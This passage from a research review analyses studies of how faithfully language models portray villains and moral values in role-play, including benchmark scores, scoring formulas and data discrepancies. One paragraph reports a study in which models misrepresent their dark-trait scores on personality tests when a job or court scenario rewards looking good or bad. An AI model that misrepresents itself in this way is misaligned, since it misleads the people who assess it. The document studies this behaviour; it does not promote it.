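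Low toxicity scores don't prove that the villains were convincing, because the rubric has no target score for a villain. If a faithful Moriarty would score 1.5, then Olmo's immoral characters, who scored 3.77, were still much too polite.

The nearly equal scores on the other four tasks are also weak evidence that models play villains as well as heroes. Nearly all the scores lie between 4.4 and 4.9 out of 5, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. LLM judges can also score too high. In an example from Samuel and colleagues, three models played a young London writer telling a friend about a painting. LLM judges gave their answers 4 to 4.5, while people gave them 2 to 3, mainly because the language didn't suit a writer. Interviews are also an easy test. In Shin and colleagues' study, personas low on a personality trait did much better when a question pointed to the trait than when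 they wrote freely.

### The gap that remains in scenes

The scene test has no toxicity rubric, and immoral characters scored lower on all three of its measures. The last three columns show by how many points.

| Model | Character Fidelity, moral | Character Fidelity, immoral | Drop in Character Fidelity | Drop in Anthropomorphism | Drop in Storyline Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.39 | 6.39 | 5.00 | 5.98 | 7.01 |
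| Qwen3-235B | 23.53 | 13.41 | 10.12 | 6.51 | 8.56 |
| Mistral-Small | 27.12 | 15.78 | 11.34 | 2.42 | 3.92 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 15.24 | 7.58 | 7.66 | 4.91 | 6.99 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 32.78 | 25.73 | 7.05 | 3.68 | 4.94 |

The drop of 5 to 11 points in Character Fidelity is the best evidence in the study that models play immoral characters less faithfully. The critic judges the performance against the profile, so a threat that suits the character should not lower the score.

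Under the scoring formula, Qwen3-235B's score of 23.53 for moral characters corresponds to a total severity of about 21 in an 18-turn scene, and its 13.41 for immoral characters to about 23. This assumes that Jun and colleagues kept the constants that Wang and colleagues chose. The immoral scenes therefore contained the equivalent of one more minor-to-moderate flaw than the moral scenes. The critic found many flaws in the moral scenes too, so the models were also far from faithful to moral characters. The true difference may be larger, because a score can't fall below zero however many flaws a scene has, and several of these averages are close to zero.

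The drop also extends beyond fidelity. Qwen3-8B lost more points for its storylines than for its characters. In the other four models, Character Fidelity fell the most, but it fell much more than the other two scores only in Mistral-Small. The critic usually found the scenes worse all round, whereas if models had merely softened their villains, it should have found unfaithful characters in otherwise decent scenes. Softening could still be the cause, since a plot about a crime can't progress when the criminal won't commit it. Alternatively, the scenes themselves may have been harder to play.

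The gap may partly reflect differences between the scenes, including the difficulty of writing a good crime drama. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each scene's opening from the character profiles, with instructions to show how the characters' goals, relationships and emotions shape the situation. A cast of criminals will therefore tend to get a different kind of scene from a cast of friends, perhaps with more conflict and deception. The characters in a scene also come from the same work, so a scene full of immoral characters might come from *Breaking Bad* and one without any from *SpongeBob*.

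Deception is also a problem for the critic. Wang and colleagues hid the characters' private thoughts from their critic, so it judged only speech and actions, but they could make up for this by showing it the conversation from the book. The critic in the study by Jun and colleagues has only the profile to go by, so it may mistake a villain's pretence for a lapse.

Human raters might catch this. The revision includes human ratings, but its text lists the rated model as Qwen3-235B, while the accompanying table lists Qwen3-8B.

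The numbers contain other discrepancies. The revision's main results give DeepSeek-v3.2 an average scene score of 44.82 for moral characters and 35.60 for immoral ones, which would be the widest gap of the five models. But the three scores that make up these averages have means of 42.82 and 37.60, a gap of 5.2 points and the narrowest of the five. In the January version, Qwen3-235B's Character Fidelity for famous characters in 18-turn scenes is 45.11 in one table and 27.55 in another. Immoral characters score lower than moral ones on every scene score in every model, so these errors make the size of the gap less certain but don't change its direction.

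### From whole characters to single fields

To find out which part of the profile lowers the score for immoral characters, Jun and colleagues took one field at a time and counted how many of the three characters in a scene had a low or immoral entry in it. As this number rose, the scene score stayed roughly level for the personality fields but fell for the motivation fields, most of all for Morality and Goal. This result is the main support for the idea that models can portray personality but not values and goals.

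However, each score covers a whole scene. The critic lists everything that went wrong with three characters, and the researchers sort the totals by what the profiles contain. The critic doesn't separately rate how well Moriarty's goal and his composure came across. A scene with immoral goals might lose points because the characters abandoned those goals, because the dialogue was stilted, or because Watson forgot that he was a doctor.

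The fields are also correlated within each character. Someone whose goal is to rule the underworld will usually have an immoral entry under Morality as well, and probably hostile relationships and a grim view of the world. A simple calculation shows how this could produce the whole pattern. Suppose that only one thing matters, namely whether the character is a villain overall, and that this costs d points. Now split the characters by any one field. If a is the share of villains in the low or immoral group, and b is their share in the other group, the field will show a gap of

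d × (a − b).

If d is 8 points, and 95% of the characters with an immoral Morality field are villains, as are 5% of the other characters, Morality shows a gap of 7.2 points. If the shares are 70% and 25% for Agreeableness, its gap is 3.6 points. If they are 50% and 45% for Extraversion, its gap is only 0.4. These shares are made up, but they show that ranking the fields by gap may only rank them by how well they pick out villains. The model could be portraying every villain's goals perfectly and getting something else wrong.

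There is a hint of this in the January scenes. The scores also fell steadily for the fields under Abilities, which include the emotions a character commonly feels and how the character expresses them. These fields are neither values nor goals, and there is no obvious reason they would be harder for a model than personality, but villains may well tend to have more negative entries there. The scores stayed fairly level for the relationship fields, even though these had shown some of the clearest gaps in the January interviews.

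### Low traits and immoral values

The comparison between fields is also flawed because the rating model sorted the Big Five fields into low and high but the motivation fields into immoral and moral. Even if the fields were independent, the comparison would mostly set harmless traits against harmful morals and goals, so the difficulty could still come from harmful content of any kind rather than from morals and goals in particular.

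Low agreeableness and low conscientiousness both overlap with bad morals. If the difficulty is with bad content, these two traits should behave more like Morality than Extraversion does, as they did in the January interviews.

The toxicity problem does not affect that part of the January version. For Qwen3-8B, characters with a positive Morality field scored 4.69, 4.62, 4.54 and 4.82 on the four tasks other than Toxicity Control. These scores average 4.67, which matches the figure in the field comparison. The averages for the other models also match, so the researchers must have left Toxicity Control out here. They included it when they compared famous with invented characters.

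The next table shows how much lower interview scores were when the field was negative (or low, for the Big Five). The first column of numbers averages the gap over the five January models, and the second over the three the researchers kept for the revision.

| Field | Average gap, all five models | Average gap, three models in both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Behaviour in close relationships | 0.14 | 0.11 |
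| Worldview | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Agreeableness | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Openness | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Neuroticism | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Extraversion | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Agreeableness ranks close to Morality, and Extraversion ranks last. Jun and colleagues acknowledge Agreeableness and Conscientiousness as exceptions to their finding that personality makes little difference. The gaps for Conscientiousness and Morality were both statistically significant in all five models. But when the researchers turned to scenes in January, they left Agreeableness and Conscientiousness out of the personality group because both had shown gaps. This made personality more likely to look harmless. The revision's list of fields that hold up well also leaves out both traits.

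The difference between traits and values depends heavily on one model. GPT-oss-120B had a gap of 0.30 for Morality, compared with 0.05 to 0.15 for the other models. Its largest drop was in Expected Action, where the average fell from 4.65 to 4.11 because its characters often failed to do what their profiles implied. In the three models that appear in both versions, a low entry for Conscientiousness lowered scores about as much as a negative entry for Morality. Carelessness was also among the traits that GPT-4o portrayed worst in free writing, although it is hardly immoral.

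Even the January gap for Morality mostly disappears in the revision. Without Toxicity Control, the three models tested in both versions had gaps of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.05 in January. In the revision, one did slightly better with immoral characters, and the other two did worse by 0.05 and 0.02. The two versions used different profiles and sorted the characters differently, so the revision isn't an exact replication. But if models had serious trouble portraying bad morals in interviews, changing the profile format shouldn't have made so much difference.

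The rating prompt counts high neuroticism as the positive end, so the neuroticism result means that anxious characters scored slightly higher than calm ones. This is a little puzzling if models simply favour agreeable people. Perhaps anxiety gives a character more to say in an interview. Calm characters may also have scored lower because more of them were villains, since composure is common in masterminds like Moriarty.

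The evidence is thinner for goals than for morality. The January interview comparison doesn't include the goal field, so any evidence that it is a weak point comes from the scenes in the revision. Those scenes compare immoral goals with moral ones, so they don't test whether models have trouble with goals in general.

### Rewriting a profile to change its morality

One way to deal with correlated fields is to change a character's morality and keep as much as possible of everything else. Jun and colleagues wrote a prompt for a language model to rewrite a single field so that the character comes across as either ethical, compassionate and helpful to others or unethical, cruel and antisocial. The new text must be within 5% of the original length, contain the same number of separate facts and keep the style. It must also be just as specific, so if the original mentions a place or a skill, the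 rewrite needs something equally concrete.

For example, the "unassailable criminal empire" in Moriarty's Goal field might become an unrivalled hospital charity. This would change only the goal's purpose and keep the sentence's length and scope.

These constraints matter because moral and immoral profiles differ in more than morality. In the January version, the negative profiles were shorter, averaging 691 words compared with 745, and a shorter profile gives the model less information. With the constraints in place, neither length nor level of detail can explain a difference in scores between an original and its rewrite.

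A model may play a rewritten famous character badly for reasons unrelated to morality. Its training data includes many stories about Moriarty the criminal and none about Moriarty the hospital founder. An evil Spider-Man poses the same problem. The invented characters avoid it, so they are the better test. The rewritten field may also clash with the rest of the profile. If a character with loving relationships and a gentle manner is given a cruel goal, a critic may mark the model down whichever part it follows.

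Because the prompt rewrites one field at a time, researchers could also use it to find out which fields matter. If only Moriarty's goal changes and the opening situation stays the same, any change in the scene score must come from the goal. But the prompt can only make a field more or less moral. If applied to Extraversion, it would turn a sociable man into a charming manipulator rather than a shy man. A fair comparison would also need neutral rewrites that make a character quieter or give him a different harmless ambition. The critic would then have to check, for each field, whether the change appeared in the scene.

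## How portrayals change from heroes to villains

In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun and colleagues sorted characters into moral and immoral, which they acknowledge may miss anti-heroes and other ambiguous figures. Comparing only two categories also can't show how bad a character has to be before the portrayal suffers. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used four moral levels in *Too Good to be Bad*. Scores fell most between well-meaning and selfish characters, and differed little between selfish characters and outright villains.

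### Four moral levels

Their test, Moral RolePlay, takes its scenes from CoSER, the collection of conversations from novels that Wang and colleagues built. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the scenes and gave each character a list of traits, from a vocabulary of 77, and one of four levels:

1. Paragons are virtuous and altruistic, like Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*.
2. Flawed-but-good characters mean well but have personal faults or use questionable methods.
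3. Egoists put their own interests first, without necessarily wishing anyone harm.
4. Villains set out to hurt others or cause chaos, like Joffrey, the sadistic boy king of *Game of Thrones*.

Villains make up only 2.6% of the 54,591 portrayals in the collection, so the researchers drew a test set of 800 characters, 200 from each level.

The prompt tells the model that it is "an expert actor" and must keep to the character's persona and tone. It then gives a short profile, the traits and the scene. Yi and colleagues framed the task as acting so that a low score would reflect poor acting rather than a refusal to engage with the subject.

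An LLM judge then looks for places where the character's speech, actions or inner thoughts clash with the traits. Because the judge sees the thoughts, it is less likely to mistake a villain's pretence for a lapse. As in CoSER, it rates the severity of each flaw from 1 to 5. If D is the total severity, Dm the severity of the worst flaw and T the number of turns the character speaks, the score is

S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × Dm + 0.15 × T.

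Suppose Moriarty speaks six times, loses his temper with Holmes (severity 3) and uses a modern expression (severity 1). The deductions total 4 and the worst is 3, so his score is 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.6.

### The drop at selfishness

The next table gives the average scores across all models, which were leading 2025 systems such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4. The last two columns show the trait counts in the test set divided by 200, the number of characters at each level.

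| Level | Average score | Positive traits per character | Negative traits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragons | 3.21 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Egoists | 2.71 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Villains | 2.62 | 0.2 | 4.7 |

The score drops by 0.43 between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, but by only 0.09 between egoists and villains. Yi and colleagues report a clear drop between the first two groups for each model they list, ranging from 0.24 for DeepSeek-v3.1 in its reasoning mode to 0.65 for Qwen3-Max.

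These differences are consistent but not large. A minor flaw lowers the score by 0.5 points, so the judge found the equivalent of about one more minor flaw in the portrayal of a villain than in that of a paragon, if both spoke equally often. The choice of model matters as much as the choice of character. On villains, the best model, GLM-4.6, scored 2.96 and the worst, Qwen3-Max, scored 2.33.

The wording of the prompt made little difference. Average scores for "You are the character of" and "You are playing the role of" differed by at most 0.06 at every level. Seven of the models can answer with or without step-by-step reasoning, and reasoning changed their averages by at most 0.05. Villains scored 2.57 with reasoning and 2.59 without it.

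Almost all of the decline in score comes between the second level and the third. The average character gains about two negative traits at that step and about two more between the third level and the fourth. Trouble with bad content alone therefore doesn't explain the decline, since it should lower the score by similar amounts at both steps. Losing good traits doesn't explain it either, because flawed-but-good characters have far fewer of them than paragons and score nearly as well.

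The character's aims change at the boundary between flawed heroes and egoists. A flawed hero may be arrogant and impulsive but still wants to do right, whereas an egoist pursues his own interests. This gives some support to the idea that models have more trouble portraying values and goals than traits. It also counts against the idea that models have trouble only with portraying harm, since an egoist need not harm anyone. Yi and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful makes it hard for them to simulate selfishness.

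But the levels may differ in other ways. Gemini assigned them partly by the character's function in the scene, and novelists tend to put egoists and villains into scenes of conflict. Yi and colleagues labelled the emotional tone of every scene, so they could have compared heroes and villains in equally dark scenes, but their main results don't separate the scores by tone. In the 2026 version, they also caution that results from novels in English may not carry over to games, historical figures or other languages.

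### Scheming turns into shouting

Yi and colleagues illustrate the typical failure with two villains from a fantasy novel. Maeve, an ancient queen and master manipulator, wants to get into the tower of King Erawan, who is powerful, cruel and suspicious of everyone. In the book, she changes shape and tries to seduce him, but he turns her down because she is his brother's wife.

Claude Opus 4.1, in its reasoning mode, wrote this scene as a shouting match. Maeve calls Erawan an "arrogant fool", and he shoves her and threatens to send her back "in pieces". GLM-4.6 wrote a wary conversation in which Maeve probes for weaknesses and Erawan, amused, reveals little. The judge deducted 16 points from Claude's scene and 8 from GLM's. If each character spoke six times, Maeve and Erawan would score 1.4 and 1.5 in Claude's version, and both would score 3.5 in GLM's.

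Claude's villains were hostile enough, but they were openly aggressive when they should have been deceitful. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety measures discourage deceptive language more than ordinary aggression.

But the aggression accounts for only 7 of the 16 points. The judge deducted the other 9 because the characters gave away secrets. Maeve reveals where a key is, and Erawan talks about his brother. Claude's habit of volunteering information as a helpful assistant could have carried over into the scene, although it may have revealed the secrets only to explain the plot. The deduction for Erawan's remark seems harsh, because he brings up his brother in the book as well.

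Scheming may be harder to write than anger because a schemer has to hide what he wants over many turns, while an angry character can say what he feels. Step-by-step reasoning gave the models a chance to plan but didn't help, which is weak evidence against this explanation. A better test would use deceivers with good motives, such as Holmes in disguise or a friend planning a surprise party. If models gave away those secrets too, the difficulty would be with portraying deception rather than evil.

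Yi and colleagues call the failure common but don't count how often it happens. Their score can't reveal it, because an inappropriate outburst and an inappropriate apology of the same severity lower the score by the same amount. So the lower scores for villains could come from softening, exaggeration or both.

*RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether models keep to a role when users push against it, checks whether villains soften. One character, Lord Malachar the Undying, is a lich-king in a fantasy game. His instructions require him to stay threatening and contemptuous and to reject any offer of redemption, friendship or alliance, so a model that has him warm to the players has broken the role. Players can use a safeword to calm or pause the scene, and the test doesn't count that as a failure. However, a model could satisfy the rule about menace by having Malachar shout all the time, without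 showing the cunning his profile also requires.

### What the trait penalties show

Yi and colleagues also averaged the judge's deductions for each trait. The average was 3.41 for negative traits, 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive traits. The researchers read this as evidence that models are worst at portraying traits that conflict with their safety training. Among villains, the traits with the highest average deductions were hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52).

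A difference of 0.25 between positive and negative traits is small next to the differences among positive traits. These are the penalties for some of the common traits, leaving out groups with fewer than ten characters:

| Trait | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient | 2.93 | 3.03 | 3.22 | – |
| Brave | 3.12 | 2.99 | – | – |
| Kind | 3.17 | 3.31 | – | – |
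| Loyal | 3.43 | 3.42 | 3.59 | 3.74 |
| Ambitious | 3.31 | 3.03 | 3.33 | 3.51 |
| Impulsive | – | 3.02 | 3.19 | 3.25 |
| Manipulative | – | – | 3.42 | 3.39 |
| Cruel | – | – | 3.46 | 3.33 |
| Selfish | – | – | 3.44 | 3.52 |

Loyal paragons had a penalty of 3.43, about the same as manipulative egoists and slightly more than manipulative villains. They also did worse than cruel villains. Safety training would hardly discourage loyalty. Loyalty may be difficult to portray because it shows in sacrifices and divided allegiances, which a short scene may not call for, whereas resilience can show in almost any hardship.

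Each character has about six traits, and any mistake in the portrayal counts towards the penalties for all of them. The penalties therefore don't measure how well a model portrayed each trait, and neither do the scores for profile fields in the study by Jun and colleagues.

In the table, loyal, ambitious, impulsive and resilient characters all had higher penalties as egoists than as flawed heroes, and the first three had even higher penalties as villains. For ambitious characters, the penalty was 3.03 as flawed heroes and 3.51 as villains. Because the trait word is the same, something else about the morally worse characters must make them harder to portray, possibly their aims, their other traits or the scenes they appear in.

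A character's overall morality seems to matter, but the morality of single traits explains little. Bad content doesn't by itself explain why a loyal hero is as hard to portray as a manipulative egoist. Values and goals could more easily explain the results for ambition, since an ambitious hero and an ambitious villain want different things, but they don't explain why loyal paragons are hard to portray either.

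The hardest and easiest villains also share many traits. Kate from *East of Eden*, who is malicious, cruel, selfish, manipulative and cold, had a penalty of 3.70. Lilith from *City of Glass* is malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative too, but also wise, and her penalty was 1.89. Openly aggressive villains were often easy. Francis Begbie from *Trainspotting*, who is violent and irritable, had a penalty of 1.29, as one would expect if models fall back on aggression. But the hardest villain, John Beecham from *The Alienist*, is also violent, as well as paranoid and withdrawn.

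Length may account for some of these differences. The easiest villain to portray, with 0.28, was Monsieur Bamatabois, a minor figure in *Les Misérables*, and a model has few chances to make mistakes with a character who has few lines. The trait penalties average over 3, but paragons fell only 1.79 points short of 5 overall, so the penalties seem to leave out the score's bonus for length.

### Caricature

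Models can also make dark characters too extreme. In a study in *Ethics & Behavior*, Nuermaimaiti Wubuli and colleagues compared responses from 404 people in China with 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek. The models answered moral dilemmas as characters with a dark trait (Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy or sadism) or a light one, such as faith in humanity. *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*, an article in the Beautiful Minds newsletter by one of the psychologists who created the light-trait questionnaire, describes the results.

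The study used the CNI model, which separates three influences on a moral decision: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Each dilemma has four versions. In two versions of an example dilemma, Moriarty could poison a sleeping guard, which a norm forbids. Poisoning him would save a trainload of passengers in one version and only a parcel of jewels in the other. In the other two, someone else has poisoned the guard and Moriarty could give him the antidote, which a norm favours. Doing so would mean losing either the jewels or the passengers' lives. *Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths* describes an original set of six dilemmas, which makes 24 versions.

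Someone who decides by norms gives the antidote and withholds the poison whatever is at stake, while someone who decides by consequences always saves the passengers.

In the human sample, people with darker traits were less sensitive to norms. The models got this direction right, but their dark characters scored close to zero on this sensitivity, as though norms played no part in their decisions. The models also gave nearly the same answers for all four dark traits, and nearly the same answers for all the light ones, even though the researchers had explained the differences in the prompt. Such a model would give the same answers for Moriarty, who would never risk his empire for the pleasure of cruelty, as for a sadist, who might.

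An earlier study provides figures for a similar comparison. Jiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When AI “possesses” personality*, tested 370 people, GPT-4 and ERNIE 4.0, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. They built one set of profiles from four good traits, such as integrity, and another from four evil traits, such as mercilessness and deceit. Each trait could be high or low. Their measure of norm sensitivity works out as

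N = (share of decisions to act when a norm favours acting) − (share when a norm forbids it).

People averaged 0.31, while GPT-4 averaged 0.39 over the good-trait profiles and −0.21 over the evil-trait ones. The negative average means that the evil-trait profiles acted more often when a norm forbade the action than when a norm favoured it. ERNIE averaged 0.36 over the good-trait profiles and 0.35 over the evil-trait ones. These averages mix high and low levels of every trait, so they don't show how a thoroughly evil character would decide.

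The effect of a single trait is easier to compare with people. Based on the correlations Jiao and colleagues report, N was about 0.68 higher in GPT-4's high-integrity personas than in its low-integrity ones. In people, N rises by about 0.09 for each point on a five-point integrity scale. GPT-4's high and low personas rated themselves three points apart on that scale, which in people would correspond to a difference in N of about 0.26. GPT-4 exaggerated the effect by a factor of about 2.6.

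ERNIE made the opposite mistake. Its high and low personas described themselves as the prompt required but made nearly the same moral decisions. Their self-ratings differed by 2.5 points, which should have produced a difference of about 0.22 in N, but the actual difference was 0.02. Both models are now old, but their results show that models can understate a moral character as well as exaggerate it.

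Extreme prompts partly explain extreme answers. The low-integrity GPT-4 personas rated themselves at 1.99, whereas the people averaged 4.11. Few people can have scored near 2, so the lifelike difference of 0.26 is an extrapolation. Without a dark prompt, models look fairly ordinary. *Lighting the Dark Side of the Model* (Kratzke, Beuter and Janneck, 2026) gave a standard questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy to 12 models, with personas that specified only age, gender or religion. The scores were mostly near human norms, slightly high for narcissism and rather low for Machiavellianism.

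The ratings in the study by Jiao and colleagues also show that one dark trait can raise the rating for another. With no persona, GPT-4 rated its mercilessness at 1.03 out of 5. When a profile specified low mercilessness, the rating rose to 2.99. Many of these profiles were high in other evil traits, and GPT-4 apparently inferred that a liar and traitor must be somewhat merciless too. Profiles that specified high mercilessness raised the rating to 4.93, so the model hadn't merged the traits completely.

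Some overlap between evil traits is realistic. Among the people in that study, mercilessness correlated at .49 with deceit and .57 with disloyalty. Three of the four evil traits also had nearly the same correlation with norm sensitivity (−.24 for mercilessness and −.22 for both slander and disloyalty), while deceit had a weaker one (−.11). So similar answers from a narcissist and a psychopath may be less of an error than the newsletter article implies, but the near-total disregard for norms is a clearer failure.

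Newer models change their scores on some dark traits more than others when they have a reason to misrepresent themselves. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Grok 4.3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. The prompts placed the models in a job application or a court assessment where looking good or bad would help them. Most models raised their dark scores when looking bad would help, especially for Machiavellianism and narcissism. Psychopathy scores changed less and varied more between models, which is consistent with the trouble earlier models had answering like a psychopath on the same test, TRAIT.

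Direct instructions to look bad had a much stronger effect than the situation alone, which suggests that a model may not fully express a dark character without explicit instructions. But Popa and colleagues measured choices in short scenarios, and a model that picks a manipulative option from a list might still be unable to manipulate anyone in a scene.

### Convincing villains and harmful output

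A more convincing villain may also produce more harmful text. *The Rise of Darkness* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Llama-3-8B on role-play dialogues in which the share spoken by villains ranged from none to half. The villains were 21 of the 95 characters in an existing collection. As the villains' share rose, the model scored better on knowledge of its characters, on their style and on negative social behaviour, but worse on tests of offensiveness and bias.

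The improvement suggests that models have had too little training on villains, who are rare even in the novels that Yi and colleagues used. The role-play tests were mostly multiple choice, though, so they can show that a model has learned what a villain would say, but not whether it could sustain Maeve's scheming through a whole conversation.

Tang and colleagues also compared nine existing models and concluded that all of them trade safety against role-play. This comparison is much weaker. If Ŝ and Û are a model's normalised safety and role-play scores, the share assigned to safety is

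P(safety) = exp(Ŝ) / [exp(Ŝ) + exp(Û)],

and role-play gets the rest. The two shares always add up to 1, so one must fall when the other rises. A model that is excellent at both gets the same even split as a model that is terrible at both. The training experiment avoids this problem because it tracks the scores separately.

Playing a villain well doesn't always conflict with safety. Tang and colleagues found that the risk is greatest when a user's request closely matches the villain's background, so that a harmful answer would also be in character. Much of what makes a villain convincing carries less risk. A model playing Moriarty can show his pride, his resentment of Holmes and his indifference to his victims without explaining how to commit a crime.

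Their proposed remedy uses this difference by training the model to set one target for safety and another for role-play before each reply, depending on the character and the request. Further training on high-risk combinations of villain and request teaches it to favour safety in those cases. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method improved safety scores and kept role-play scores about the same or slightly higher. The training on high-risk cases improved safety further but slightly lowered role-play scores.

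## Ordinary values and goals, with no villain involved

Dr Watson, Sherlock Holmes's friend and assistant, values loyalty and wants to help Holmes solve his cases. Neither is immoral, so safety tuning shouldn't interfere with portraying them. If models still portray them less well than Watson's good nature, values and goals are themselves hard to portray.

Models can usually choose actions that fit an ordinary value when the prompt names it, but when the prompt gives only a character's background, such as politics or occupation, the models' moral judgements often change only slightly. There is too little evidence to say how faithfully models represent ordinary goals.

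### Keeping the same values from one conversation to the next

*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether characters played by language models keep their values when the subject changes. The models played 60 characters from Tolkien's Middle-earth and 50 real people. Each model exchanged a few messages in character about grammar, chess, history, a poem or a joke, then answered the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measures Schwartz's ten basic values.

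Their main measure for characters was rank-order stability, which psychologists use to study how people change over time. It shows whether characters keep the same order on a value from one conversation to another. Suppose that after a chat about chess, a model's answers rank Watson first for benevolence, then Holmes, Inspector Lestrade and Moriarty. After a joke, Holmes comes first and Watson second. If n is the number of characters and d is how many places each one moves, the usual rank correlation is

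1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n × (n² − 1)].

Two of the four characters move by one place, so the result is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8, where 1 would mean no change. Kovač and colleagues averaged the results over all pairs of topics and all ten values.

The most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, averaged only 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the real people. Two versions of GPT-3.5 averaged 0.20 and 0.15 for the Tolkien characters, and the Llama 2 and Phi models also did badly. A few messages about chess could apparently change whether Gandalf valued tradition more than Frodo did. Stability fell further as the conversations grew longer.

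These results don't show that values are harder to keep stable than traits, because the study didn't give the characters a personality questionnaire after the same conversations. Personality scores also shift with context, as Tosato and colleagues found when they changed the order of the questions. The very short prompts also named the character without describing any values, so the model had to work out how much Gandalf, for example, cares about tradition.

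Newer models are much steadier, at least when no conversation comes between the persona and the question. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave 15 models 100 short persona descriptions and had them answer the 30 questions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as each persona, on a scale from 0 to 5. They asked each question ten times per persona to separate differences between personas from random variation within one.

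Let μ(p, q) be the average answer of persona p to question q, and σ(p, q) the standard deviation of its repeated answers. Moral robustness is

R = 1 / [average of σ(p, q) over all personas and questions].

Moral susceptibility is

S = average over all questions of [standard deviation of μ(p, q) across personas].

If Watson always rates the importance of loyalty at 5 and Holmes always rates it at 3, their consistency raises robustness and the difference between them raises susceptibility. A model that gives every persona the same answer has high robustness but no susceptibility.

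The next table gives both quantities. The third column is 1/R, the typical variation, in points, when the same persona answers the same question again.

| Model | Robustness (R) | Variation within a persona (1/R) | Susceptibility (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.70 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.04 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.73 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.48 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
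| GPT-4o Mini | 12.86 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 12.28 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 11.31 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.96 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 9.75 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.59 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.37 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.08 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.33 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Grok 4 | 3.31 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.27 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

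In every model, answers differed more between personas than within one. Even in DeepSeek V3, the least robust model, the typical difference between personas was more than twice the variation within a persona. But Costa and colleagues ran the models at a low temperature, a setting that reduces random variation. When they raised the temperature for the OpenAI models, robustness fell quickly.

Robustness depends heavily on the developer. The model's family accounted for 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale) but had no statistically significant effect on susceptibility. Costa and colleagues infer that pretraining shapes susceptibility and later training shapes robustness. This is plausible, but they didn't compare models before and after the later training, and model families also differ in their pretraining.

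Neither quantity measures persona fidelity, because nobody decided in advance how each persona should answer. A model that assigned each persona an arbitrary set of morals and stuck to it would score well on both. High scores show only that the persona affects moral answers consistently.

### The values that hardly move

Some values stay nearly the same whatever the persona. In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) gave seven models 200 random personas for each of two values questionnaires. The personas consisted of facts such as age, income, occupation, religion and country. On average, about 60% of the answers fell on a single option of the six-point scale.

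To compare values, the researchers calculated an inertia index:

I = 1 − H / log₂ 6, where H = −(sum of p × log₂ p).

Here p is the share of answers for each of the six options, and H is the entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread. The index is 1 when all personas choose the same option and 0 when they choose all six equally often. An even split between two options gives 0.61.

| Moral foundation | Inertia index | Share of answers on the two commonest options |
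|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.50 | 91% |
| Harm | 0.46 | 89% |
| Loyalty | 0.20 | 68% |
| Authority | 0.19 | 66% |
| Purity | 0.17 | 62% |

Lee and colleagues read this pattern as a built-in preference that persona prompts can't override. But the study didn't compare the personas with real people, who might give similar answers. For example, one of the questions is whether hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person could do. A persona of a 54-year-old farm manager with two children has no obvious reason to disagree. Strong agreement across personas is an error only if the people they represent would disagree more.

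When a fact about the persona did bear on a value, models responded to it. In the three models for which the researchers could separate the effects, non-religious personas averaged 2.48 on Tradition and Orthodox ones 4.32. Religion had much less effect on Universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and for nature). Lee and colleagues caution that the models may be repeating a stereotype about Orthodox believers.

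The newer models that Costa and colleagues tested show the same division. Averaged over the 15 models, the standard deviation between personas was 0.63 points for harm, 0.55 for fairness, and about 0.91 for loyalty, authority and purity. One persona raised the average rating for authority from 2.55 to 4.58. Another lowered the rating for harm from 4.11 to 2.91, so harm ratings can also shift when the persona description implies they should.

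Models can therefore express a range of ordinary values, including traditional ones that a typical AI assistant doesn't stress. This is evidence against the idea that values are inherently hard to change with a persona. The values that change least are ones that most people share, but safety tuning would also be expected to protect them, so it's unclear from these results which reason explains the small change.

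### Personality and moral judgement in the same personas

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both personality and moral judgement with the same 1,144 personas. Each persona had 26 attributes, including its Big Five levels, politics, religion, occupation and hobbies. Eight models answered a 44-item Big Five questionnaire as each persona, then judged who was in the wrong in 131 everyday disputes. Both tests used a five-point scale.

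The researchers were looking for "persona collapse", in which a model makes different personas behave alike. One of their measures is the effective number of answer options that the personas use for a question:

E = 1 / (sum of p²),

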